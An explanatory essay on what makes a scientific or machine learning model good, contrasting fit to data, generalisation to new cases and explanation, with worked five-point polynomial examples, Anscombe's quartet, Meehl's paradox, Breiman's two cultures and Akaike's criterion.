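# Is a good machine learning model one that fits the phenomenon well? Fit, generalisation and explanation in scientific modelling

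## What fit, generalisation and explanation mean

A scientific model represents some part of the world. It might be an equation for a planet's orbit or a neural network that sorts images of tissue into healthy and cancerous. There are usually several competing models of the same thing, and scientists need a way to choose between them. The natural criterion, that the best model is the one that best describes the phenomenon, is ambiguous because "best describes" has at least five meanings, which can favour different models.

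The best description may be the one that fits the data in hand most closely, with the smallest differences between the model's outputs and the recorded values. It may be the one most accurate on data not used to build the model. It may be the shortest, counting the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) traces this rule to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978. The best description may also be the one truest to the mechanism, with parts that correspond to the real causes. Or it may be the one most useful for its builders' purpose.

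Fit, in the strict sense, is how closely a model agrees with the data used to build it, and belongs to the first reading. Generalisation means doing well on cases not used in the fitting, and belongs to the second. Explanation concerns why the phenomenon is as it is, and belongs to the fourth.

### Phenomenon, data and model

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, used the melting point of lead to distinguish data from phenomena. An experimenter measures the same sample many times with the same instrument, and the readings scatter a little. These readings are the data. The phenomenon is the melting point itself, about 327 °C. The experimenter infers it from the mean of the readings, which no single reading has to equal, by assuming, for instance, that the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative.

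Theories explain phenomena rather than individual readings. A theory of molecular structure can account for lead's melting near 327 °C, but it cannot account for a particular thermometer reading, which also depends on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer and how quickly the observer noticed the change. A model that reproduced every reading exactly would therefore fit the effects of these other factors as well as the melting point of lead. Fitting the data thus differs from fitting the phenomenon, although we can learn about the phenomenon only through the data.

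The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* likewise distinguishes models of phenomena from models of data. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function that gives a prediction from an input, with parameters set by earlier measurements. Newton's law of gravity and a neural network both qualify. Gambhir et al. take it as an axiom that the two kinds of model differ only in size. That is a strong claim, but it causes no problems for questions about error, since the same definitions apply to both. Fitting, or training, picks one function from a model class, such as all straight lines or all the functions that a given network can compute.

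### Training error and true risk

A model h turns an input x into an output h(x), and a loss ℓ measures how bad a wrong output is. The usual loss for numerical outputs is the squared error, (y − h(x))². We can now define four quantities.

- The training error is the average loss on the n cases used for fitting: R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).
- The true risk is the expected loss on a new case (X, Y) from the same source: R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)].
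- The test error R′(h) is the average loss on held-out cases, which the analyst kept out of the fitting.
- The generalisation gap is the difference between true risk and training error: R(h) − R̂(h).

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the same scheme for classification. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the true risk is the probability of misclassifying a new case. The true risk depends on the full distribution the data are drawn from, so it cannot be calculated from the data alone, but the test error is an estimate of it.

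All this assumes that every case, old or new, is drawn independently from one unchanging source. R(h) is an expectation over that source, so without a single source it would have no single value. Independence makes the average loss of a model chosen in advance settle towards its true risk as cases accumulate. Sterkenburg and his co-authors call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, and a test set cannot confirm it, because the test cases usually come from the same place as the training cases.

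Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a network to detect breast cancer metastases in patches of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which stained its slides differently. Both figures describe performance on unseen cases, so it is incomplete to say that the model generalises without specifying which cases it generalises to.

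Even when the assumption holds, a fitted model's training error tends to be lower than its true risk. Shalizi (2016), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, writes each candidate's training error as its true risk plus a random term that depends on the sample. For any one candidate, this term averages out to zero. But fitting selects the candidate with the smallest sum, which tends to have a negative random term as well as a low true risk. A class with more capacity, one flexible enough to match many different data sets, is more likely to contain a candidate whose training error is low by chance.

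### Five points and two curves

Suppose an experimenter records y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and gets 0.2, 0.7, 2.3, 2.8 and 4.1. The phenomenon is the relation y = x, and the rest is noise. One analyst passes a polynomial of degree four, a quartic, through all five points. There is exactly one:

y = 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.55x(x − 1) − 0.367x(x − 1)(x − 2) + 0.171x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

Another analyst fits a straight line by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and gets y = 0.04 + 0.99x. The line misses the points by 0.16, −0.33, 0.28, −0.21 and 0.10. For comparison, the table also includes the true relation and a flat line at the mean of the data.

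| Model | Sum of squared errors on the five points | Output at x = 3.5 | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartic | 0 | 3.07 | 12.2 |
| Least-squares line | 0.267 | 3.51 | 4.99 |
| True relation, y = x | 0.270 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Flat line, y = 2.02 | 10.07 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The quartic fits these five points best, followed by the least-squares line and then the truth. The least-squares line fits better than the truth because the fitting tilts it slightly towards the noise in these points, and that advantage would vanish on a fresh sample. The quartic overfits. It follows the noise all the way, which brings it closer to the sample but increases its error on new cases. The flat line has the opposite fault, underfitting, because it can't follow the slope whatever the value of its one parameter.

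The quartic is off by 0.43 at x = 3.5, which is interpolation between known inputs, and by 7.2 at x = 5, which is extrapolation beyond them. In a second sense of "interpolation", a model interpolates its training data when it fits every point exactly, as the quartic does regardless of where it is later tested. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) warns against confusing the two senses. It defines the first using the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With one input variable, the hull is the interval from 0 to 4. With hundreds of variables, as in images, a new case almost never falls inside the hull of any data set of realistic size, so nearly every prediction is an extrapolation by this definition. The hull is only a rough guide to difficulty. Points outside it are usually harder to predict, but *Modeling Generalization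 in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a point just outside the hull and close to known cases can be easier than one in a sparse region inside it.

The same pattern appears with more than five points. Shalizi drew twenty points from a parabola with noise, fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 9, and tested them on twenty thousand new points from the same source. Training error fell with every increase in degree, as it must, because each polynomial is a special case of the next degree up. Error on the new points was lowest at degree 2, the degree of the true curve, and the higher degrees did far worse.

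### Noise, bias and variance

A single sample cannot show whether the quartic was unlucky or is bad in general. Imagine, then, that the experimenter repeats the five measurements many times with fresh noise of variance σ², and that both analysts refit their curves each time. Write f(x) for the true relation and f̂(x) for the fitted one. The expected squared error on a new outcome at x splits into three parts:

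expected squared error = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

The first part is noise in the new outcome, which no model can remove. The second is squared bias, the square of the distance between the average fitted curve and the truth. The third is variance, which measures how much the fitted curves differ from sample to sample.

The quartic has no bias, because a straight line is a quartic whose higher terms are zero, and over many repetitions the fitted quartics average out to y = x. But its variance is large. The quartic's output at x = 5 is y₀ − 5y₁ + 10y₂ − 10y₃ + 5y₄, where y₀ to y₄ are the five recorded values. Squaring and adding those weights gives a variance of 251σ². The straight line is also unbiased, and its variance at x = 5 is 1.1σ². The flat line has the smallest variance, σ²/5, but its average output is 2 where the true value is 5, so its squared bias is 9.

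The textbook lesson is that more flexible models have less bias and more variance, so the analyst should look for the best compromise between bias and variance. The lesson is sound for many problems, but it also depends on which new cases the analyst has in mind.

### Old inputs and new inputs

Many writers use "in-sample error" for the training error, but statisticians often use it for the error on new outcomes at the same inputs. This second error is relevant to an agronomist who chose five doses of fertiliser and plans to use the same five next year. Statisticians call this setup a fixed design. In a random design, the inputs of the new cases are also newly drawn, as when a hospital admits new patients.

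For least squares in a fixed design, Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the expected excess of in-sample prediction error over training error as 2σ²p/n, for p fitted coefficients and n points. Corrections such as Akaike's criterion build on this kind of result. In the five-point example, the excess is 0.8σ² for the line and 2σ² for the quartic, which gives in-sample prediction errors of 1.4σ² and 2σ². So if the only future inputs were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the quartic's error would be less than 50% larger than the line's. At x = 5, the prediction error is 2.1σ² for the line and 252σ² for the quartic.

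Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that much of the surprise at modern machine learning comes from applying intuitions about fixed designs to random ones. In a fixed design, every model that fits its training data exactly has the same prediction error, 2σ², with one σ² from the noise in the training data and one from the noise in the new observations. Exact fit is therefore harmless only when there is no noise. At new inputs, the error depends on the model's predictions away from the training points, which exact fit does not determine. This is why double descent, a second fall in error as models grow beyond the size at which they fit exactly, can appear only in random designs.

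The familiar trade-off between bias and variance can fail at new inputs, even for very simple methods. Curth's example is the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average outcome of the k training cases closest to the new one. A smaller k makes the method more flexible. At a training input, k = 1 gives no bias, because the nearest case is the input itself. At a new input, the nearest case is some distance away, and averaging several neighbours can come closer to the truth. In Curth's simulation, with 100 training cases and five input variables, raising k from 1 to about 10 lowered both bias and variance.

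Error is usually larger at new inputs than at old ones. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares it is never smaller on average. The result does not extend to every method. In ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, a heavy penalty can make the variance lower at new inputs than at old ones. Fixed designs also remain relevant, because, as Curth notes, training inputs recur whenever records are coarse, for example when a survey reduces age to "under 50" and "over 50". In those cases the old worry about fitting the data exactly still applies.

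### Splitting the data

Analysts seldom know the distribution that generated their data, so they estimate a model's true risk by holding some data back. They usually fit each candidate model on a training set, compare the candidates on a validation set, and measure the error of the chosen model on a test set that played no part in fitting or choosing it. The test set is necessary because the model with the best validation score may have won partly by luck. When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into K equal parts, fits the model on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. The average of the K errors is the estimate. When K equals the number of cases, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

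Leave-one-out cross-validation works even on the five points. The straight line, refitted to four points at a time, has a mean squared error of 0.13 on the points left out, compared with a training error of 0.05. A polynomial fitted exactly to the same four points each time has a mean squared error of 7.24 on the points left out. The analyst could therefore have rejected the exact fit without collecting new measurements.

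That bad score measures the rule "pass a polynomial through everything" rather than the quartic itself, because the models tested were cubics, each determined by four points. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a general version of this for least-squares linear models: cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the one model actually fitted. They also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because every case is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

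Advice on how many parts to use has shifted. Shalizi gives the traditional warning that the models fitted in leave-one-out share almost all their data, so averaging their errors removes little noise. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, proved that to a first approximation the variance of K-fold cross-validation does not depend on K, and that under reasonable conditions on the model leave-one-out has the smallest variance. Leave-one-out still takes a lot of computing time.

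### Where explanation comes in

Every method described so far aims at accurate prediction. Shalizi points out that an Earth-centred model can predict the positions of the planets very well, although its parameters refer to nothing real. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, but on most accounts such a model does not explain the planets' motion.

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) treats explanation as causal and distinguishes it from prediction by which parts of the error researchers try to reduce. To explain, researchers try to match the fitted function to the causal relation that a theory proposes, so they mainly try to reduce bias. When the aim is prediction, they try to reduce the combined error from bias and variance, and may accept a model they know is false if the fitted model varies less from sample to sample.

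The five points also show this. Suppose the true slope is some small number β instead of 1, so that the flat line is the wrong model. Averaged over the five inputs, the flat line has a squared bias of 2β² and a variance of σ²/5, while the sloped line has no bias and a variance of 2σ²/5. The flat line therefore predicts better whenever β is less than about 0.32σ. A forecaster who somehow knew the slope was that small would predict better by leaving it out, but a scientist asking whether x affects y could not leave it out, because the slope is what they are trying to learn.

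## The view that a good model is one that fits the data

Agreement with the recorded data is the easiest of the five standards to check, and scientists rarely keep a model that fails it badly. The argument for this standard begins with failed predictions. If a theory implies a reading of 5 and a careful experimenter gets 9, either the theory or another assumption in the derivation, perhaps one about the instrument, is false. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, stressed that this inference is deductive. The inference from a successful prediction to the truth of the theory is much weaker, because false theories also have true consequences.

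Real readings contain noise, so agreement comes in degrees. Maximum likelihood, a standard method of fitting, gives those degrees a precise meaning. The analyst writes down the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to each recorded outcome, and multiplies these probabilities over the sample:

L(θ) = ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The best-fitting θ makes this product largest. When the noise is normal with a fixed variance σ², the logarithm of L is a constant minus Σ(yᵢ − h(xᵢ))²/2σ², so maximising the likelihood is the same as least squares. Under fairly mild conditions, if the model class stays fixed while independent cases accumulate, the estimate converges on the true distribution if the class contains it, and otherwise on the member closest to the truth in average log-probability. So with plenty of data and a modest class, the best fit is the best available description.

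Poor fit can also rule a model out. If the experimenter knows that the noise in the five points has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, dividing the sum of squared errors by σ² gives the chi-square. For a correct model, this should be close to the degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of fitted parameters. The least-squares line has a chi-square of 4.3 on 3 degrees of freedom, which is within the usual range for a correct model. The flat line has a chi-square of 161 on 4 degrees of freedom, whereas a correct model would exceed 20 only about once in 2,000 samples.

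The residuals, the differences between recorded and fitted values, also show what is wrong with the flat line. They rise with x (−1.82, −1.32, 0.28, 0.78, 2.08), so the model lacks a slope. Nineteenth-century astronomers reasoned the same way about Uranus, which strayed from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used the discrepancies to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune in 1846.

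### Fit to the data and fit to everything observable

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that the aim of science is agreement with observation. On his view, constructive empiricism, accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, which is to say that all its claims about observable things and events are true. Its claims about unobservable things such as electrons or fields may also be true, but accepting the theory does not require believing them.

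The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives van Fraassen's more exact definition of empirical adequacy. Presenting a theory means specifying a family of structures, its models, and picking out certain parts of them, the empirical substructures, as candidates for representing observable phenomena. "Appearances" are the structures that experimental and measurement reports can describe. The theory is empirically adequate if the appearances are isomorphic to the empirical substructures of at least one of its models, meaning that the two match part for part and relation for relation. "Observable" means observable by the unaided human senses. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because a person close enough would see them.

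The definition of empirical adequacy covers all actual observable phenomena, past, present and future, including those that nobody will ever observe, so it demands far more than fit. The quartic passes through all five readings, but it gives 12.2 at x = 5, where readings would cluster around 5. It is empirically inadequate even if nobody ever takes a reading there. Van Fraassen accepts that belief in empirical adequacy goes well beyond the evidence, because we will never have all the results of measurement.

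The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected that our present evidence does not favour "adequate to all observable phenomena" over "adequate to all phenomena observed so far", so an empiricist who distrusts leaps beyond the evidence might be expected to accept only the weaker claim. In *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism*, Asay and Bordner describe a standard between the two, manifest adequacy, which requires a theory to be right about everything that anyone has observed or ever will observe.

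Rosen himself objects to such weaker standards by imagining an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. Only she may dig the last unexamined site, and she could destroy it instead. If science aimed only to be right about observed urns, destroying the site would fully protect her theory, yet a real scientist would dig. Asay and Bordner think a defender of manifest adequacy can answer this objection. But even their standard covers observations nobody has made yet, so it too requires more than fitting the data in hand.

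Full empirical adequacy may be too strict a requirement for working science. Richard Healey objects that scientists accept many theories they know do not account for all the relevant observations. The usual reply is that acceptance comes in degrees, and a scientist can commit to a theory that gets most of the phenomena right. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, question the requirement more broadly, because good theories also help people understand and manage the world.

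### Four data sets with the same fitted line

Fit statistics can mislead even about the data a model was fitted to. In 1973 the statistician Frank Anscombe constructed four sets of eleven points, which Futility Closet (2021) reprints. The sets look very different when plotted, but they have the same means and standard deviations. *Inverse Sampling of Degenerate Datasets from a Linear Regression Line* (2021) reports that least squares gives the same line for each set, y = 3.0 + 0.5x. R², the share of the variance in y that the line accounts for, is 0.67 for all four.

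| Set | Pattern of the points | What the common line gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I | Scatter around a rising line | Nothing obvious |
| II | A smooth arch | The relation is curved |
| III | Ten points almost exactly on a line of slope 0.35, and one far above it | One point tilts the line |
| IV | Ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19 | The slope depends on a single point |

In set II the residuals are −1.90 at both ends and +1.27 in the middle, and they change smoothly in between. A quadratic matches all eleven points to within about 0.01. The line's R² does not reflect this pattern, because it is calculated from the sizes of the errors regardless of their order.

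Allowing for measurement error does not remove the problem. *How Analytic Choices Can Affect the Extraction of Electromagnetic Form Factors* (2019), a nuclear physics paper, added error bars to Anscombe's points and obtained a chi-square per degree of freedom of one for all four sets, which physicists usually read as a good fit. *Sterile Neutrinos* (2016) describes a similar real case. Physicists looking for a hypothetical extra type of neutrino combine data from experiments in which neutrinos of some type appear with data from experiments in which they disappear. The two groups of experiments are in tension, yet the fit to all the data together looked good. Fitting many subsets separately would expose such conflicts, but it took too much computing power. Physicists instead introduced a statistic that compares the combined fit with fits to parts of the data, but they were still unsure how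 to interpret the resulting probability.

Plotting the residuals would have revealed the arch in Anscombe's data. But it would not always show which model is best, because several models can fit the same data equally well. *Performance is not enough* (2023) gives an example with three correlated input variables, where four models perform alike but relate the inputs to the outcome differently.

### Roberts and Pashler on good fits

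Suppose the residuals look clean as well. Psychologists have often treated a close fit by a mathematical theory as strong support for it. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, called this a mistake, because a good fit leaves out three things that a reader needs to know:

- **What the theory could not fit.** A theory with enough free parameters can match almost any result, and a match with one particular result is then no achievement.
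- **How firmly the data rule those outcomes out.** A theory may exclude a great deal, but if the error bars are wide, the data may be compatible with the excluded outcomes too.
- **What other outcomes were plausible.** A theory that forbids people from getting slower with practice does forbid something, but hardly anyone expected them to get slower.

One of their cases was a theory that Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe published in 1993 about how teenagers first have sexual experiences. It treats the behaviour as contagious, so that a teenager's chance of starting depends on contact with experienced peers. Rodgers and Rowe's equations fitted survey figures on the prevalence of sexual behaviour at different ages well. But the share of people who have ever done something almost always rises with age, so many models with adjustable rates would come close to such figures, including models without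 contagion.

Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin, though not end, with good empirical fits. Roberts and Pashler answered that a good fit supports a theory only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. They seem right about evidence, since an initial test that every theory passes does not separate good theories from bad ones. But Rodgers and Rowe had a point about the order of work, because a contagion model that could not reproduce the survey figures would not have deserved further tests.

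Roberts and Pashler also made a historical claim, that psychology apparently offers no case of a theory that rested mainly on close fits and went on to produce clear progress. This claim is harder to assess, because successful theories usually collect other kinds of support along the way. They recommended working out which outcomes a theory excludes, and then checking whether plausible alternatives would have contradicted it. (Philosophers dispute whether it also matters that the theory came before the data.)

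Flexibility has proved difficult to measure. One proposal was to calculate the share of all possible data patterns that a model can produce. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model flexibility analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, rejected this share as a measure of how persuasive a fit is. It depends on what the analyst counts as possible, and it ignores noise in the data. The habit that Roberts and Pashler criticised, judging models by fit alone, has persisted, although Vanhasbroeck (2025) reports that researchers are growing more sceptical of it.

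### Meehl's paradox

Meehl, himself a psychologist, argued in 1967 that more precise measurement makes it harder for a false theory to fit the data in physics, but easier in much of psychology. A physical theory typically predicts a number, and as measurement improves, the range of results compatible with that number narrows. A psychological theory typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another. The researcher then tests the null hypothesis that there is no such difference, and counts its rejection as support for the theory.

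In psychology, a difference is almost never exactly zero. Meehl and David Lykken examined 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, in a sample of over 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They found that 91% of the pairs of variables had a statistically significant association. If some difference nearly always exists, a worthless theory will predict its direction correctly about half the time, and a sufficiently precise study will detect the difference. So as precision improves, the chance that a worthless theory passes the test rises towards one half.

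A calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 0.05 standard deviations, and a worthless theory predicts its direction no better than a coin toss. Suppose also that a correct theory would have implied a difference of 0.5. For comparison, a second worthless theory predicts that the difference is exactly 0.1. The tests use the usual 5% level. "Support" is the chance that a correct theory passes divided by the chance that the worthless one does. A pass should multiply the odds of the correct theory against the worthless one by this factor.

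| | 100 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless theory passes, direction only | 6% | 49% |
| Support from passing | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| Worthless theory passes, exact value | 94% | 6% |
| Support from passing | 1.0 | 16.5 |

The first two rows depend on the assumption that a correct theory would produce a large difference. If a correct theory also implied a difference of only 0.05, the support from passing would rise slightly with the larger sample, from 1.6 to 2. In either case, a very precise test of direction can do little more than double the odds.

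Meehl (1990) later described the contrast as one between strong theories, which predict numbers, and weak ones, which predict only a direction or an association. He conceded that the argument is less convincing for randomised experiments, although he thought it held there too. A commenter on Gelman's *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) added that a directional prediction can face a serious test when the opposite result is plausible, as when a treatment might do harm.

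The statistician Gelman wants psychologists to build the best models they can and improve them as data expose their faults. He does not want them to imitate physics, because he expects any precise model of human behaviour to be badly oversimplified. Rodgers, whose contagion model Roberts and Pashler had criticised, has argued that modelling should replace null hypothesis testing. That would give researchers something more definite to test, but Roberts and Pashler's questions about flexibility would still apply.

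### When fit counts as evidence

A misfit larger than the noise counts against a model, but the fault may lie in an auxiliary assumption. If people score no higher on an alertness test after drinking coffee, the test may be a poor measure of alertness. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* discusses this sort of case. Gershman (2019) calls an auxiliary assumption ad hoc when it adds unconfirmed claims specifically to accommodate contrary evidence. The existence of Neptune was at first an assumption of this kind. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and general relativity explained the anomaly in 1915. Assuming either planet improved the fit, so astronomers could find out whether it existed only by searching the sky.

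A good fit supports a model only to the extent that the model could have fitted badly. The quartic has a chi-square of zero, but it also has zero degrees of freedom and would have passed through any five readings at those inputs. Its exact fit is therefore no evidence for it. Nor does the exact fit alone show that the quartic will predict badly, since large neural networks often fit every training case and still do well on new ones. The straight line could have fitted the same five points badly. If the true relation had been y = x², the best line would have had a chi-square of about 224 on 3 degrees of freedom, instead of 4.3.

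## The view that a good model is one that predicts new data

In their 1989 textbook on generalised linear models, Peter McCullagh and John Nelder wrote that at first sight a good model seems to be one that fits the data very well. They rejected fit as a measure of quality because adding parameters improves it even when the model is no better. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, quoted the remark and agreed with the criticism, but thought the problem was easy to fix. He wrote that analysts should still compare the model's outputs with recorded outcomes, but should use outcomes that were not used to fit it.

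On this view, a model is good to the extent that its true risk is low, and its training error matters only as a clue to that risk. Breiman and the philosopher Elliott Sober both valued accurate prediction for its own sake. Low true risk might also be valuable as a sign of something else, such as a correct account of the mechanism.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman, who left academic probability theory and worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining a statistics department in 1980, pictured every statistical problem as a black box in which nature turns inputs x into an outcome y. One culture, which he thought included 98% of statisticians, assumes a particular random process inside the box, such as a linear equation plus noise, then estimates its parameters and checks it with tests of fit. The other culture, which had developed mostly outside statistics, treats the inside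 of the box as unknown, looks for any function that predicts y well from future values of x, and judges that function on held-out data.

Breiman's consulting work shows why he preferred the second approach. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, which is cheap to measure. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 to build a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectrum and kept 5,000 for testing. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. He applied the same standard to his attempt to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, which he abandoned as a failure because the final model raised too many false alarms.

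He also thought the first culture's checks were weak. When he simulated a problem with seven input variables, standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear. William Cleveland, a pioneer of residual analysis, admitted at a seminar in 1993 that the method could not reveal lack of fit in more than four or five dimensions. A residual plot shows the arch in Anscombe's second data set because that data set has only one input variable.

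Breiman's main example used data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each. Since 32 of them died, predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, the usual data model for such outcomes, was wrong on 17.4% of held-out cases. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown on random resamples of the data, was wrong on 12.3%.

The two methods also gave different results for which variables mattered. The regression's coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 did, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. The forest identified variables 12 and 17, and a regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, better than the regression on all 19. Breiman concluded that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying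 process. The example better supports the weaker conclusion that poor accuracy is a reason to distrust a model's coefficients. The difference in errors between the forest and the regression amounts to about eight patients, and Breiman himself stressed that many models often predict about equally well while giving different accounts of which variables matter. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and he found that many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the best.

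### How a false model can predict better than a true one

Sober reached a similar position through a different argument. In 1994, he and Malcolm Forster had introduced philosophers to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's work on predictive accuracy. Sober (2002) used that work in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* to revive instrumentalism, the view that the point of a theory is to predict. Ernest Nagel had objected that this view differs from realism in name only, because if true theories predict best, scientists who seek accuracy will choose the same theories as those who seek truth.

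Sober replied that most scientific models contain adjustable parameters, which someone has to estimate before the model can predict anything. For example, one model might give two large populations of corn plants the same mean height, while another lets the means differ. The first is surely false, since two large populations never have exactly equal means. If samples average 62 and 64 inches, the first model, once fitted, predicts a mean of 63 inches for both populations, and the second predicts 62 and 64. The second fits the samples better. But as with the small slope in the five-point example, the false model predicts better on average when the true difference is small, which here means smaller than the standard error of the measured difference.

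Sober granted Nagel that if someone knew the true means, no other numbers would predict better. His slogan was "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". A biologist can know that the equal-means model is false and still judge that, after fitting, its predictions are closer to the truth than its rival's. This makes sense of biologists' common practice of testing a hypothesis nobody believes, that DNA changes at exactly the same rate in two lineages, and sometimes declining to reject it.

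Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gave two examples that count against making prediction the only aim of science. An archaeologist who maps bone fragments may want to know whether they came from one source or two, even though there are no more fragments to find. And the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone correctly predicts the return of every spring, although it is false. These examples do not count against Sober's argument, which requires only that truth is not the sole aim of science.

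### Akaike's correction

If data are scarce, an analyst may not want to hold any back. Akaike found a way to estimate a model's predictive accuracy from the same data used to fit it. Predictive accuracy here is the log-likelihood that a model fitted to one data set gives to another from the same source, averaged over all the pairs of data sets that the source might produce. The maximised log-likelihood, log L, is biased upwards as an estimate of this average, because the analyst uses the same data to choose the parameters and to score them.

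Norton works through the correction for a coin. If a fair coin gives 42 heads in 100 tosses, the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.42, with a log-likelihood of −68.03, while the true chance of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −69.31. If another 100 tosses give 55 heads, the log-likelihood of the 0.42 estimate on the new tosses is −72.23, while that of the true chance is still −69.31. To find the average size of these two differences, we write p for the true chance, p̂ for the share of heads in N tosses, and Δ for p̂ − p.

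1. On the tosses that produced it, the estimate p̂ scores higher than p by about NΔ²/2p(1 − p).
2. On new tosses, p̂ scores lower than p by about the same amount, on average.
3. Over many samples, Δ² averages p(1 − p)/N. Each of the two amounts therefore averages ½, whatever the values of p and N.
4. So log L overstates the estimate's performance on new tosses by ½ + ½ = 1.

With d coins, each with its own unknown chance, the excess is d. Akaike proved more generally that log L is too high by about k, the number of adjustable parameters, so log L − k is an approximately unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy. (Akaike's own criterion, the AIC, is this quantity multiplied by −2, so lower values are better.) For 100 tosses, the fixed value of 0.5 has the higher score, log L − k, when there are between 43 and 57 heads, and the estimated chance has the higher score otherwise.

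The five-point example works in the same way. By Rosset and Tibshirani's formula, the sum of squared errors of a fitted polynomial with k coefficients is on average 2kσ² larger on new outcomes at the same inputs than on the data used to fit it. Dividing by 2σ² turns this into a difference in log-likelihood, which is again k. If the noise has a known standard deviation of 0.3, then 2σ² is 0.18 and the scores are as follows.

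| Model | k | Sum of squared errors | Minus the sum over 0.18 | Score after subtracting k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 10.07 | −55.93 | −56.93 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.267 | −1.48 | −3.48 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.249 | −1.38 | −4.38 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.240 | −1.33 | −5.33 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5.00 |

The straight line ranks first, although three of the other curves fit better. The quartic would rank above it only if the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.21, because the line's errors would then be too large to attribute to noise.

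Akaike's score can also compare models when neither is a special case of the other, which the usual significance tests cannot do. Sober's example uses observations of where two species of lizard perch in Jamaica. A biologist can use the score to compare a model in which only the time of day matters with one in which only species and perch height matter. The Bayesian information criterion penalises parameters more heavily than Akaike's score because it is meant to assess something different, the probability of the model.

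Sober lists three assumptions behind the theorem. The first is that a fitted model's distance from the truth is its average shortfall in log-probability, known as the Kullback-Leibler distance. The second is that new data come from the same source as the old, with the same relation between inputs and outcomes and the same distribution of inputs. The third is that repeated estimates of each parameter follow a normal distribution, which usually requires a large sample. Norton adds that the true distribution must belong to the model, since otherwise the penalty needs further terms. But for least squares with known noise, k is the exact correction for predicting new outcomes at the old inputs, at any sample size and even if the curve has the wrong shape.

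The assumption about inputs matters because the line's lead of 1.52 over the quartic applies to new readings at x = 0 to 4 and does not show that the quartic misses by 7.2 at x = 5. Wayne Myrvold and William Harper have described other cases in which the model with the best Akaike score extrapolates badly. Norton replied that nobody should expect good extrapolation unless the true hypothesis is among the models compared. That condition is not enough, because the quartic model includes the true line, with the higher terms set to zero, and still extrapolates badly.

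### The sub-family problem

Forster and Sober noticed that an analyst can manipulate scores on Akaike's criterion. The analyst can take the quartic that passes through all five points and fix its coefficients, so that the "model" consists of that single curve. It has no adjustable parameters and its sum of squares is zero, so its score is 0, better than any in the table. Yet the curve is unchanged and will predict just as badly. Since an analyst can always do this, the best-fitting curve seems to score best after all. They called this the sub-family problem.

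Forster and Sober's own answer used an analogy. Someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale, tosses a coin, and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. The result is right on average, but anyone who sees the coin land heads knows that this result is too high. Forster and Sober argued that the score of a very simple model that lies very close to the data is also known to be too high.

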